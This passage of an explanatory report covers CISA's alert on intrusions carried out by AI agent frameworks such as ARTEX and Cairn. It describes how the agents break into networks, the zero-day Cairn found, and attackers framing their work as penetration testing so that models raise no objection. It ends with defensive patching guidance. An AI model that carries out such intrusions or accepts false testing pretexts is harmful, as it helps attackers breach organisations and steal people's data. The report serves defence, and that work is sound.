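# CISA's December 2026 guidance on containing intrusions run by AI agents

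## What CISA published and whom it addresses

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security, helps government bodies and private organisations protect their computer systems. At the start of December 2026 it published a short document, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, which tells organisations how to prepare for intrusions in which attackers leave much of the work to AI agents. An intrusion is an unauthorised entry into a computer network, together with whatever the intruder does there. An AI agent is a program built around a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots. A person gives it a goal and some tools, and it works through many steps without anyone choosing each one.

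CISA classes the document as an alert. The web version is dated 30 November 2026, but CISA emailed it to subscribers at 9:42 the next morning, so press accounts differ by a day. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) gives 30 November, while *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) gives Tuesday 1 December. CISA's Canadian counterpart, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, contributed to the text. CISA credits the Centre in one line at the end and does not mark which parts the Centre contributed. Otto reports that the Canadian government had also discovered agentic activity, and said on 30 November that it might take some public web pages offline while it installed security fixes.

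### The force of an alert

CISA's page *Cybersecurity Alerts & Advisories* defines alerts as "concise summaries" of cybersecurity topics and reserves the term "cybersecurity advisory" for in-depth reports. Advisories often describe an attacker's tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), which range from broad aims to particular steps. They often also list indicators of compromise (IOCs), which are traces, such as an IP address or a file name, that suggest a known attacker was present. The December document is not an advisory by CISA's definitions, although some journalists called it one, and it lists no IOCs.

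CISA's alerts are not binding. CISA "urges" organisations to act immediately, but it sets no deadline, asks for no report back, and supplies the information "as is". To issue orders, it uses binding operational directives (BODs). Federal law, as reproduced in govinfo's *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents*, defines a BOD as "a compulsory direction to an agency" for protecting federal information and systems from a known or reasonably suspected threat. The Secretary of Homeland Security develops these directives and oversees how agencies carry them out. They do not apply to national security systems, such as those for intelligence work or military command, or to states, cities or companies.

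The alert refers readers to one binding rule in its advice on security updates. This is BOD 26-04, a June 2026 directive on which updates to install first. CISA (2026) made the directive compulsory for federal agencies and offered it to everyone else as a practical tool. A federal agency that delays an urgent update may therefore breach the directive, but a private hospital would not, and neither would breach the alert.

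Advice can have consequences even when it isn't legally binding. John Strand, owner of the security firm Black Hills Information Security, told Zurier that such warnings may make some organisations uncomfortable, because those organisations may later have to answer for how they responded.

### Agentic offensive frameworks and "super intelligence"

CISA calls the attackers' software an agentic offensive framework (AOF) and defines AOFs as LLM-driven frameworks that use "super intelligence (SI) agents to automate stages of offensive cyber activities". The framework is the software that connects the model to hacking tools and feeds the results back to it. Because the definition refers to "stages", a tool qualifies whether it automates one part of an attack or all of it, so an incident "involving" an AOF may have included a good deal of human work. CISA probably took the term from Google, whose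 threat researchers used it a month earlier in *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), a blog post that CISA lists among its resources.

"Super intelligence" here means artificial intelligence, not machines that outthink people, which is what the AI industry usually means by the term. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), that told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". The rule applies to letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). As *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains, the order gives SI the definition that AI already has in federal law, which is roughly a machine-based system that makes predictions,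 recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people have set.

An "SI agent" in the alert is an ordinary AI agent. CISA writes "AI" only inside names, such as the title of a Canadian advisory. The FBI follows the same rule, and its 5 December warning about "SI-enabled campaigns" concerns AI in the everyday sense. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) covers that warning.

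CISA gives five examples of AOFs: ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) describes all five as platforms for penetration testing. Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find the weak points first, but the same software works just as well without permission.

ARTEX is the best known. According to Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), a developer using the pseudonym Autumn-27 put it on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026 for authorised testing, and attackers were using it within weeks. PentAGI has a web page where the operator can watch the agents work, and Talos found more than 700 copies reachable over the internet. HexStrike connects to AI programs the user already has, such as the coding assistant Claude Code. Greig reports that Cairn turned up in intrusions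 Google studied at US aerospace companies, and Amazon linked it to Chinese hackers who broke into several universities in Asia.

CyberStrikeAI shows how hard it is to withdraw such a tool. The Chinese security company ThreatBook bought it in late September and then withdrew the open-source version because attackers were abusing it, according to The Hacker News's *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026), published on the date of CISA's alert. By then GitHub users had copied the project more than 1,300 times, and independent copies remain available.

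CISA introduces the five names with "such as", and an organisation that looked only for those five would miss other frameworks already in use. Talos also tracks Hephaestus, and Italy's national cybersecurity agency has described attacks through DeepSeek Harness.

### The incidents behind the alert

CISA writes that by November 2026 it had observed and responded to "numerous incidents" involving AOFs in the United States. The victims included federal civilian agencies, which are roughly the parts of the executive branch outside the military and the intelligence services; state, local, tribal and territorial governments; and critical infrastructure organisations, which run services the public depends on, such as power and water.

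CISA says the incidents are "numerous" but gives no count. It names no victims and publishes no indicators of its own, and it refers readers to the FBI, the Canadian and British cybersecurity agencies, Google and Microsoft for more detail. When Greig asked how many federal agencies AOF breaches had affected, a CISA spokesperson declined to elaborate.

Greig discusses the alert alongside a series of breaches that the departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture had disclosed in the preceding weeks. Otto goes further, writing that recent breaches at the CIA, the Treasury and the College Board, a nonprofit, have links to AOFs. CISA confirms none of this in the alert, so readers cannot tell which of these breaches, if any, are among the "numerous incidents" it mentions.

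The word "incident" is imprecise. The law that defines binding operational directives uses it for an event that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" information or a system, and also for an imminent threat of breaking security policy. Under that definition, an attack stopped at the first machine and the theft of a whole database each count as one incident. CISA does not say whether it uses the word in this sense. The alert is good evidence that attackers are using AOFs against American public bodies, but almost no evidence of how often they succeed or how much damage they do.

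### An intrusion, stage by stage

A hypothetical regional water utility has 2,000 servers and other machines. Most are office computers and the servers that run email, billing and maintenance records. A few must be reachable from the internet, including those that run the website where customers pay their bills and the gateway staff use to log in from home. Another group controls the pumps and water treatment. The utility has a handful of IT staff and nobody watching for alarms at night. Louis Eichenbaum of the security company ColorTokens told Zurier that a real water utility may be in this position.

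An intrusion begins with reconnaissance. The attacker searches the internet for the utility's machines and works out what software each one runs. The attacker then finds a way in, which may be a stolen password or a vulnerability, a software flaw that lets an outsider do something the owner never intended. Suppose the gateway's maker has released a patch, a fix for such a flaw, but the utility has not yet installed it. The attacker exploits the flaw and now controls one machine out of 2,000. Security people call this initial access.

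The attacker values the gateway mainly for what can be found on it, above all credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that people and programs use to prove who they are. One of these might belong to the utility's nightly backup program, which uses a service principal, an identity for an application rather than a person. If the backup program can read every server, so can anyone who holds its key. With enough credentials, the attacker gains privileged access, meaning control of an account or system with administrator-level powers.

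The attacker's spread from the first compromised machine to others is called lateral movement. Along the way, the attacker usually adds an extra account, hides a program, or otherwise arranges to get back in after the utility has patched the gateway (persistence). The attacker then carries out the goal of the intrusion, which might be copying customer records out of the network (exfiltration), encrypting the billing servers and demanding a ransom, or interfering with the pumps.

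Real intrusions are less orderly than this. A stolen administrator's password gives privileged access at the first step, and an attacker who reaches a new machine starts reconnaissance again from there. Still, attackers divide the work along similar lines. In the campaign that Italy's agency described, as Otto recounts it, the framework ran six agents. One assigned tasks and checked the results, and the other five gathered information, mapped targets, found vulnerabilities, broke in and stayed inside. Once they controlled one machine, they used it to reach systems with no direct connection to the internet, which in the utility's case could include the machines that run the pumps.

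The utility's staff have to notice the intruder, which is detection, and then stop the intrusion from spreading, which is containment. For example, they could cut the gateway off from the network or disable the backup program's account. Disconnecting an office laptop causes little disruption, but disconnecting a machine that controls pumps could cause much more. Harry Thomas, co-founder of the security company Frenos, told Zurier that the person who gets a warning at 2 a.m. at a small water utility may first have to work out what they can disconnect without interrupting the water supply.

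### What CISA asks organisations to do

CISA's premise is that AOFs increase the speed and scale of attacks, with more organisations attacked and more routes tried against each, but do not change attackers' methods or the vulnerabilities they target. CISA therefore concludes that the old principle of defence in depth, which means layering protections so that one failure does not expose everything, matters more than before. The guidance groups its ten actions under three headings.

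| Group | Action | What CISA asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce exposure | Limit internet-facing assets | Take systems off the public internet; where that is not feasible, add compensating controls (substitute protections) |
| | Manage patches | Install security updates promptly, starting with the highest-risk vulnerabilities; if an update has to wait, consider removing the system or adding compensating controls |
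| | Adopt phishing-resistant multifactor authentication (MFA) | Require a second login proof that a fake site cannot capture and reuse; eliminate older login methods |
| | Use least privilege | Give accounts, roles and processes only the permissions they need; let public-facing appliances and service principals reach only the internal resources their tasks require |
| | Segment networks | Put physical or logical boundaries inside the network to limit the effect of a break-in |
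| Enhance detection | Collect and offload logs | Send records of activity to a separate security information and event management (SIEM) platform, a central log store that raises alarms; monitor it and protect it from tampering |
| | Improve detections for automated intrusions | Watch for high-volume bursts of activity, disabled security tools and abnormal outgoing traffic |
| Plan and practise response | Create and rehearse response plans | Exercise playbooks (written procedures for one type of incident) for attacks on public-facing systems, compromised identities, abuse of the permissions that programs use to call one another, and exposed secrets or credentials |
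| | Identify system owners | Designate people who may carry out preapproved and tested containment actions |
| | Practise forensic collection | Make sure that teams can quickly preserve evidence: diagnostic files, copies of disks, individual files and the contents of memory |

CISA addresses all ten actions to "organizations" and offers no shorter list for small ones, so the invented utility, with its handful of staff, gets the same list as the Treasury.

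Only one of the actions, the one about system owners, mentions containment by name. Eddy (2026) headlined TechTarget's 3 December report *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, but that wording is the journalist's, not CISA's. The alert sets no deadline for containing an intrusion. The headline is still a fair reading of that one action, since a night-shift technician who already has permission to disable an account can do so without waking a manager to ask.

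## How AI agents change an intrusion

CISA's premise is that AOFs change the speed and scale of attacks but not the methods or the vulnerabilities, which readers can check against published cases. If CISA is right, defenders mostly need to apply the protections they already know about, with fewer gaps and less delay. If attackers' agents often find unknown flaws, prompt patching protects organisations less than the alert implies, because those flaws don't have patches yet.

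### How ARTEX and Cairn work

An attacker installs ARTEX on their own server and enters a goal in ordinary language through a web console. ARTEX has no language model of its own, so it sends the goal to an outside model, which splits it into steps. Specialized agents run hacking tools to carry out those steps. The results go back to the model, which picks the next step or, if something has failed, proposes another approach. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) describes this loop and adds that a framework can run it against many targets in parallel. The victim's machines never hold a copy of ARTEX, though the agents may install other programs there to keep control.

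The attacker also chooses the model. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), ARTEX can use American models such as Claude and GPT, but the attackers' copies that researchers analysed mostly used Flash models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. These models are fairly capable and cheap, and they had no visible safeguards when the attacker described the work as penetration testing, a claim attackers can easily fake.

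Some attackers use AI models without paying for them. In November, Amazon described Chinese-linked groups that used ARTEX to steal credentials for AI services, then used those credentials to run the search for more. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports this finding and a second campaign, in which attackers used deepfakes to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges.

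Cairn follows the same loop but is less specialised. The operator gives it an objective and a starting point, such as a server's address, and it coordinates several agents. Eyal Sela of the security company Gambit Security considers it more significant than ARTEX because nothing in Cairn's structure is specific to hacking. A more general tool, he said, is less predictable in how it solves a task (Greig, 2026, *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*).

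### A Cairn campaign against universities

One of the most detailed public accounts of AI agents carrying out intrusions comes from a Cairn server that an attacker left open to the internet with no login. Amazon found the server on 10 September, and it held the operator's prompts and the agents' whole history. The campaign had started two days earlier and ran for about 48 hours, according to *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026). The operator had given the agents a list of university servers in East Asia and one goal, "obtain shell access", meaning the ability to run commands on a machine. Amazon links the operator to China with moderate confidence, based on the prompts in Simplified Chinese, the time settings and the choice of targets.

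Most of the attempts failed. On one server, the agents tried more than 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords over more than six hours and never got in. They also worked on a database at one university for about 16 hours, taking 148 steps, without success. That averages one step every six and a half minutes, which is slow for a machine, although a single recorded step may have covered many commands. A person could have kept that pace for an afternoon, but few would have continued for 16 hours without a break while making no progress.

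The agents were more successful against a server running MONAI Label, an open-source program that researchers use to label medical scans. They mapped the program and found that its upload feature let someone with no account write files outside the intended folder. About 11 minutes after they began mapping the program, they were writing files to the server.

The 11 minutes in the headlines cover only part of the break-in. The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) reports that the agents gained root access, meaning full control of the machine, only later and in a separate session. The operator then gave them a connection into a second university's network, which ran the same software. Greig reports the second break-in as fact; The Hacker News writes that Amazon believes it happened but has not confirmed it.

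### What people still do

The Cairn operator chose the universities, set the goal and opened the way into the second network, while the agents chose the methods. The Hacker News finds the same division of work across the campaigns documented so far, with people picking the targets and overseeing the runs. The FBI's description of ARTEX is compatible with this. It says ARTEX needs "minimal human interaction" once someone has set the objective, which means that people still choose the victims but don't have to approve each step.

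People may also take over again once the agents are in. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen attacks that left a foothold for later activity by agents or humans. Defenders therefore can't assume that the attacker has given up when a burst of automated activity stops.

People still choose the targets, so it still matters whether an organisation has something that spies or thieves want. It matters less than it did, because attackers who need little effort for each target can also try less promising ones. In October a China-based group that the security company CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries on several continents. It planted malware at nine of the organisations, a success rate of under 5 per cent. That rate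 would discourage a team working by hand far more than one that had automated most of the work.

Cairn's users include thieves and suspected spies. By late October, at least three groups, some seeking lasting access and others money, had abused it to hack more than 100 organisations, according to *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* (Arghire, 2026).

### The FBI's warning about ARTEX

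On 13 November the FBI issued a Flash (a technical notice about a current threat) on ARTEX. According to the Flash, attackers have used the tool since at least August 2026, affecting ten sectors that include finance, government, energy, health care and law. In the campaign with the clearest harm to individuals, financially motivated attackers stole personal information about roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions.

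The most quoted figure in the Flash is that some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. This figure comes from Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026), published on 21 October, so the Flash does not independently confirm it. Microsoft's report covers one group, which it calls Storm-0940 and considers aligned with the Chinese state. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, reports that Microsoft saw the group reach privileged access that quickly "in multiple instances", and that most of its targeting failed.

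Three hours is therefore the time some of ARTEX's quicker successes took, not an average. It runs from when the attacker turns to a target, before a defender could notice anything, to when the attacker gains privileged access, before any theft. Defenders in such a case have less than three hours, and how much less depends on when they get the first alert.

The FBI also reports that ARTEX produces a great deal of conspicuous traffic, which may set off alarms, though the speed of the attack leaves defenders little time to act on them. In one set of its observations, the agents tried several ways of moving to domain controllers, the servers that check passwords and permissions for a Windows network, but endpoint protection (security software on individual machines) blocked them. However, the FBI also observed agents listing the Windows machines that lacked one brand of this software, so an organisation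 that has installed it on most of its machines may find the attacker on the rest.

### How many ConnectWise customers the attackers got into

ConnectWise sells software for managing other organisations' IT. Its Cloud Backup service used an application that could sign in to customers' tenants, which are their separate areas in Microsoft's cloud. Storm-0940 obtained the application's credentials, which it could try on thousands of organisations at once. The invented water utility had the same weakness on a small scale, in a backup program whose key opened every server.

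The FBI first wrote that this compromise "enabled access to more than 2,250 downstream tenants". JC Post, a local news site, reprinted the notice six days later in *FBI warning* (2026), where the same sentence has "attempted sign-ins" instead. The FBI seems to have corrected itself, and the later wording is the one to use. It agrees with EconoTimes' *Microsoft Ties Storm-0940 to Compromised ConnectWise Application Credentials* (2026), which cites Microsoft for the attempted sign-ins, and with The Hacker News' account of 5 December. The confusion may have started with Microsoft's own wording. Kapko's *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (2026) quotes Microsoft's researchers as writing that the group used ARTEX to "reach" the 2,250 tenants at 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute, and a reader could easily take "reach" to mean "enter".

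Some of the attempts succeeded. Microsoft saw the attackers active in the systems of multiple ConnectWise customers, according to Coker (2026), in *Microsoft*, and EconoTimes adds that in some accounts they explored and changed application credentials. None of these reports says how many customers they got into. At 2,900 attempts a minute, trying each of 2,250 tenants once takes about 47 seconds, so the number of tenants targeted mostly reflects how fast the attackers' software could make attempts.

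An ordinary script could have guessed passwords just as fast, and attackers have automated password guessing for many years. An agent helps after the attacker gets in, when somebody has to look around, work out what the stolen identity can do and decide where to go next. That work used to take a skilled person's time at every victim. Microsoft stresses this change. *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI* (Burke, 2026) quotes the company on agents that work through weekends and holidays and try several ways in at the same time.

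### Why removing ARTEX from GitHub did not end its use

On 8 October the developer of ARTEX took the project off GitHub and announced that it would become closed source. The developer acknowledged that criminals had abused the tool but denied responsibility for what they did with it.

By then, anyone who wanted the code could already have a copy. GitHub users can make a fork, a complete copy of a project that they can keep and alter, and deleting the original doesn't delete its forks. ARTEX also had no central service for its developer to switch off. Each attacker runs it on a private server and gets the model from a different company, so old copies still work. The FBI lists forks, translated versions, archived copies and a commercial edition called ARTEX PRO among the ways people can still obtain it.

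An English translation appeared on GitHub the day the original disappeared. By 24 November, users had forked it more than 6,900 times and given it nearly 18,500 stars (GitHub's bookmarks), according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). The FBI estimates that the original received 1,500 to 2,000 stars in its first ten weeks.

New consoles rose from fewer than 10 a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week after the removal, so the removal plainly failed to stop the spread of ARTEX. The Hacker News presents it as a takedown that backfired, but nobody has shown that it sped up the spread. Microsoft, Google and the FBI all published warnings about ARTEX in the same period, and each warning made more people aware of the tool.

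### Counting consoles

Researchers can search the internet for ARTEX consoles by the small browser-tab icon they all share. The FBI gives a total of over 1,600 exposed consoles as of early November, while The Hacker News reports 8,427 from a study by the security company Intezer.

The FBI's figure of 1,600 counts what was online at about one time and comes from Censys, an internet-scanning company. The Censys post, *ARTEX* (Lake, 2026), published on 5 November, gives 1,465 hosts. A host is one machine on the internet and may run more than one console, which could explain the difference. The difference could also come from a later scan.

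Intezer counted every console that appeared between 1 June and 24 November, including those that had since gone offline. Half of them stayed reachable for eight days or less, so the total soon exceeds the number online on any given day. Intezer's total is reasonably consistent with Censys's count. The 7,596 consoles Intezer found from after the removal come to about 1,100 new consoles a week. If each lasted eight days, about 1,250 would be online at once, and the 1,458 that stayed up for a month or more raise that number. Intezer's figure for the final week of its data, about 4,200, is easier to compare with Censys's count than the total is. It is still much larger than Censys's, partly because it covers a whole week and partly because ARTEX kept spreading through November.

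Neither figure is a count of attackers. Security researchers and authorised penetration testers also run ARTEX, and one attacker can run several consoles. Intezer counted internet addresses, so a console that moved to a new server appears twice. The counts also miss consoles that careful attackers hide behind firewalls, where scans can't find them. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that at least a tenth of the exposed copies sat alongside other malicious tools, but this is weak evidence of the share run by bad actors, because penetration testers keep many of the same tools. The counts are good evidence that ARTEX is easy to get and spreading quickly, but they aren't enough to estimate how many groups use it against victims.

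### Whether the methods and vulnerabilities are the same

The broadest support for CISA's premise comes from the NCSC, which on 24 November reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. Organisations in several sectors had told it of incidents involving AOFs, mostly ARTEX. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the agency's conclusion that attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and that the agents' tools offered nothing a typical attacker lacked. The difference, in the NCSC's view, was that the frameworks work faster, search exhaustively, adjust at once when something fails and cost little to run. An attacker can now find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

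The FBI's Flash also suggests that the methods are not new. The FBI classified the activity it had seen from ARTEX using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of known attacker techniques, and existing entries covered scanning, breaking in, staying in and spreading. This is limited support because the catalogue's categories are broad. "Exploit Public-Facing Application", for example, covers both flaws patched years ago and flaws never seen before.

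The NCSC's evidence is also limited, because the NCSC learns mainly of attacks that somebody noticed, and current frameworks are noisy. An attacker who quietly used an unknown flaw would be less likely to appear among its cases, so the finding describes typical attacks well but is weaker evidence that there are no exceptions.

Amazon found one of those exceptions, the MONAI Label flaw. It judged with high confidence that the flaw was a zero-day, a vulnerability that attackers exploit before the software's maintainers know about it, because it could find no fix, warning or earlier mention of it. The maintainers have since confirmed the flaw, and the public register of vulnerabilities lists it with a severity of 9.8 out of 10. Cairn's agents were the first to find it on the public record, though someone else may have known of it privately.

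CISA knew about this case. On 23 November, a week before the date on its alert, it added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting and gave federal agencies three days to deal with it, Constantin reports. The agencies may have found that deadline awkward, because the maintainers had corrected the source code in October but had not released a corrected version as of 21 November. Until then, the practical advice was to turn on the login and block outsiders from reaching the server.

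This particular flaw was new, but its type was well known. Programmers have known for decades that a program should check where an uploaded file will end up, yet the latest release of MONAI Label, from 2024, lacked that check and came with its login switched off. The agents found the flaw by applying a standard test to neglected software. The FBI similarly observes that ARTEX does well against systems such as supplier portals, old services and staff applications, which get less attention than an organisation's main systems.

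Google's evidence is harder to weigh. The central finding of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker: Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold* (2026), published on 16 November, is that an AI framework autonomously weaponised flaws in real attacks, according to the headline of Arghire (2026). Weaponising a flaw means turning it into a working attack, and an agent that does this alone has taken over a job that used to need a specialist. But attackers can also weaponise a flaw that the software's maker has just announced, in which case the agent shortens the time defenders have to install the patch. Google's finding counts against the premise only to the extent that the flaws were previously unknown. Otherwise it supports CISA's view that speed is the problem.

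The premise holds for most attacks. None of these cases is a good counterexample on methods, since the agents guessed passwords, abused stolen credentials and exploited careless programming, as human intruders do. The premise is too strong on vulnerabilities, because at least once agents found and used a flaw that had no patch, within minutes. The same approach should work on other obscure programs that few people have checked. An organisation can't rely on patching to protect those programs, so it has to keep them off the internet and limit what an intruder could reach by breaking into them.

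AI agents also change who can attack, which "speed and scale" does not cover. The FBI warns that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex intrusions against several targets. The NCSC's statement that the tools add nothing for a typical attacker is consistent with this, because beginners gain abilities that the typical attacker already had. This may matter more than zero-days for a small organisation, which has been protected partly because skilled intruders were scarce and had more worthwhile targets.

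The premise also describes the autumn of 2026 and may not hold for long. The NCSC itself warned that future frameworks might prioritise stealth, which would remove the noise that now helps defenders. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), a follow-up post on newer models from early December, says that progress in frontier AI changes every organisation's risk.

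## Reducing what an attacker can reach

CISA groups five measures under "Reduce Exposure". Taking systems off the internet, patching them and strengthening logins make it harder to get in. Least privilege and segmentation limit how far an intruder can go once inside. These measures protect an organisation even if nobody notices the attack, which matters at the invented water utility, where nobody watches for alarms at night.

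### Taking systems off the internet

An outsider can attack a machine directly only if it accepts connections from the internet. Patching removes known flaws one at a time, while taking the machine off the internet stops outsiders from directly exploiting any of its flaws, including ones nobody has found. If the universities had kept MONAI Label on an internal network, Cairn's agents could not have attacked it from outside, though an intruder already on that network still could have.

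Organisations can't count on attackers overlooking a machine. In CSO Online's *CISA asks CISOs* (2025), Johannes Ullrich, dean of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, says outsiders scan and find systems within minutes of their exposure. Attackers may not need to scan. Cisco Talos reports that frameworks such as Hephaestus use Censys and a similar search engine, Shodan, along with services that organise leaked passwords.

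Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, argues that being obscure no longer protects an organisation now that attackers have AI agents. In *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*, Zorz (2026) summarises Roth's proposal of "defensive minimalism", which means cutting what attackers can reach down to the few capabilities people need for their jobs. It is practical for agents to search custom applications, forgotten subdomains and even the change history of an organisation's code. If a programmer once saved a password in public code, it stays in that history after the file is deleted, so the organisation has to change the password. Taking a server offline doesn't help.

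CISA's Internet Exposure Reduction Guidance, from June 2025, gives the practical steps. An organisation starts by listing what it has on the internet. For each item, as CSO Online describes the guidance, it asks:

- whether operations depend on the exposure, and what business need justifies it
- whether a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection that staff log in to first, or MFA could restrict access
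- whether the software is up to date

It then disconnects or restricts whatever doesn't need to be public, secures the rest and repeats the review regularly.

Suppose the utility's staff believe that five of their machines can be reached from the internet, but a scan finds 14 (the numbers are illustrative). The extra nine include a test copy of the payment website and a remote-desktop service that a contractor opened years ago. Staff switch off six of the 14 and move four behind the gateway, where people must log in to reach them. The other four, including the payment website and the gateway itself, stay public. Before disconnecting anything near the pumps, staff need to know who uses the connection. CISA advises operators to first assess the effects on safety and operations and consult the partners who depend on the system.

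This measure usually fails because the list is wrong. Forward Networks' *Responding to CISA Binding Operational Directive 26-04* points out that a machine that looks internal may still be reachable through a forgotten address-translation rule or a misconfigured cloud gateway. Forward Networks sells software that maps such connections, but the problem is real. Security Affairs reports that in 2023, soon after CISA ordered federal agencies to protect the pages administrators use to control network devices, Censys found hundreds of federal devices with such pages still open to the internet.

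Staff can check their list by scanning the organisation's addresses from outside its network. Ullrich considers Shodan and Censys helpful but no replacement for regular scans. CISA also scans some organisations' systems itself. *CISA Shares Internet Exposure Reduction Guidance* (2025), from the water sector's information-sharing body, WaterISAC, tells utilities to treat reducing exposure as a continuous priority. With only one scan a year, staff would not find a service that a contractor opens the following week until the next scan.

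### How BOD 26-04 ranks vulnerabilities

Machines that must stay public need patches, and most organisations have more patches waiting than staff to install them. The alert refers them to CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), the directive of 10 June, which sets a deadline for each vulnerability according to four questions:

- Is the affected machine publicly exposed?
- Is the vulnerability in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, the list of flaws that attackers are known to have used?
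- Can an attacker automate every step of exploiting it?
- Does the attacker gain total or only partial control?

CISA publishes its answers to the last three questions for every vulnerability in the public register, so an organisation only has to work out how exposed its own machines are.

The four answers can combine in 16 ways. *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, from CERT/CC, a vulnerability research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the deadline for each combination. The table below compares exposed and unexposed machines.

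| In KEV? | Automatable? | Control gained | Deadline if exposed | Deadline if not exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days and forensic triage | 3 days and forensic triage |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 3 days and forensic triage | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 3 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
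| No | No | Total | 14 days | Next major upgrade |
| No | No | Partial | 60 days | Next major upgrade |

Forensic triage means checking for signs that someone has already broken in. It matters because a patch fixes the vulnerability but does not remove an intruder who has already used it.

An agency that takes a machine off the internet often gets more time to patch it. For an automatable flaw that gives total control but isn't in the catalogue, the deadline goes from three days to 60 days. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the deadline stays at three days, presumably because an intruder who gets in some other way could use the flaw to spread quickly.

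CISA was already using similar reasoning to set deadlines in August. It added six flaws to the catalogue on one day and gave agencies three days for two of them and two weeks for the other four, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026). The three-day group included a flaw that let outsiders run their own code on a NetScaler gateway without logging in, while the two-week group included a 2015 flaw that was useful only to someone already on the machine.

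### Whom the directive binds

The directive binds federal civilian agencies. ExecutiveGov reports that it revokes BOD 19-02, which covered vulnerabilities in internet-accessible systems, and BOD 22-01, which created the KEV catalogue in 2021. Agencies had to update their policies at once and their processes within 60 days. The deadlines in the table apply from 7 December 2026, a week after the date on the alert.

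Contractors have to comply only if their contracts say so, although CISA told agencies to review those contracts. FedRAMP (2026), the government programme that approves cloud services for federal use, made matching rules mandatory for cloud providers by the same date. AFCEA reports that CISA "strongly encouraged" state and local governments and critical infrastructure operators, which would include the water utility, to follow the directive.

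The implementation guidance that CISA published with the directive gives a timeline in hours, starting when CISA adds a flaw to the catalogue, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. Within two hours, an agency should know whether the flaw calls for forensic triage. During the first day, it should save any data in memory that would be lost when the machine loses power, and only then install the patch. By the end of the third day, it should have a report on what it found. These are recommended practices, and the utility's few staff could hardly follow them if CISA added a flaw on a Friday evening.

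### Ranking three vulnerabilities at the water utility

Suppose the utility follows the directive voluntarily and learns of three vulnerabilities on the same morning. All three are invented for this example.

| Vulnerability | Exposed? | In KEV? | Automatable? | Control gained | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the login gateway | Yes | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days and forensic triage |
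| Flaw in the payment website | Yes | No | Yes | Partial | 14 days |
| Flaw in the maintenance-records server | No | No | No | Total | Next major upgrade |

The gateway comes first on any method of ranking. The directive puts the website second because anyone on the internet can attack it with a script. The records server comes third because an attacker has to be inside the network already to attack it, and then has to do work that is hard to automate. If staff ranked the machines by the damage a successful attack could do to each, they would patch the records server before the website, because the server's flaw gives total control.

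Staff have to repeat the ranking whenever the catalogue or the network changes. For example, if CISA adds the records server's flaw to the catalogue, its deadline becomes 14 days. If a contractor then opens that server to the internet, the deadline drops to three days, with forensic triage. After patching, staff also need to confirm that each machine is running the new version, because an update that is waiting for a restart does not yet protect the machine.

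AI agents could make CISA's answers about automation less reliable. CERT/CC defines a flaw as automatable if attackers can reliably automate everything from finding the target to exploiting it. Some flaws used to fail that test because a person had to adapt the attack to each target, but agents are good at adapting attacks. If CISA is slow to revise its answers, the directive's 60-day and next-upgrade deadlines will be too late for some flaws.

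### Whether patching can keep pace

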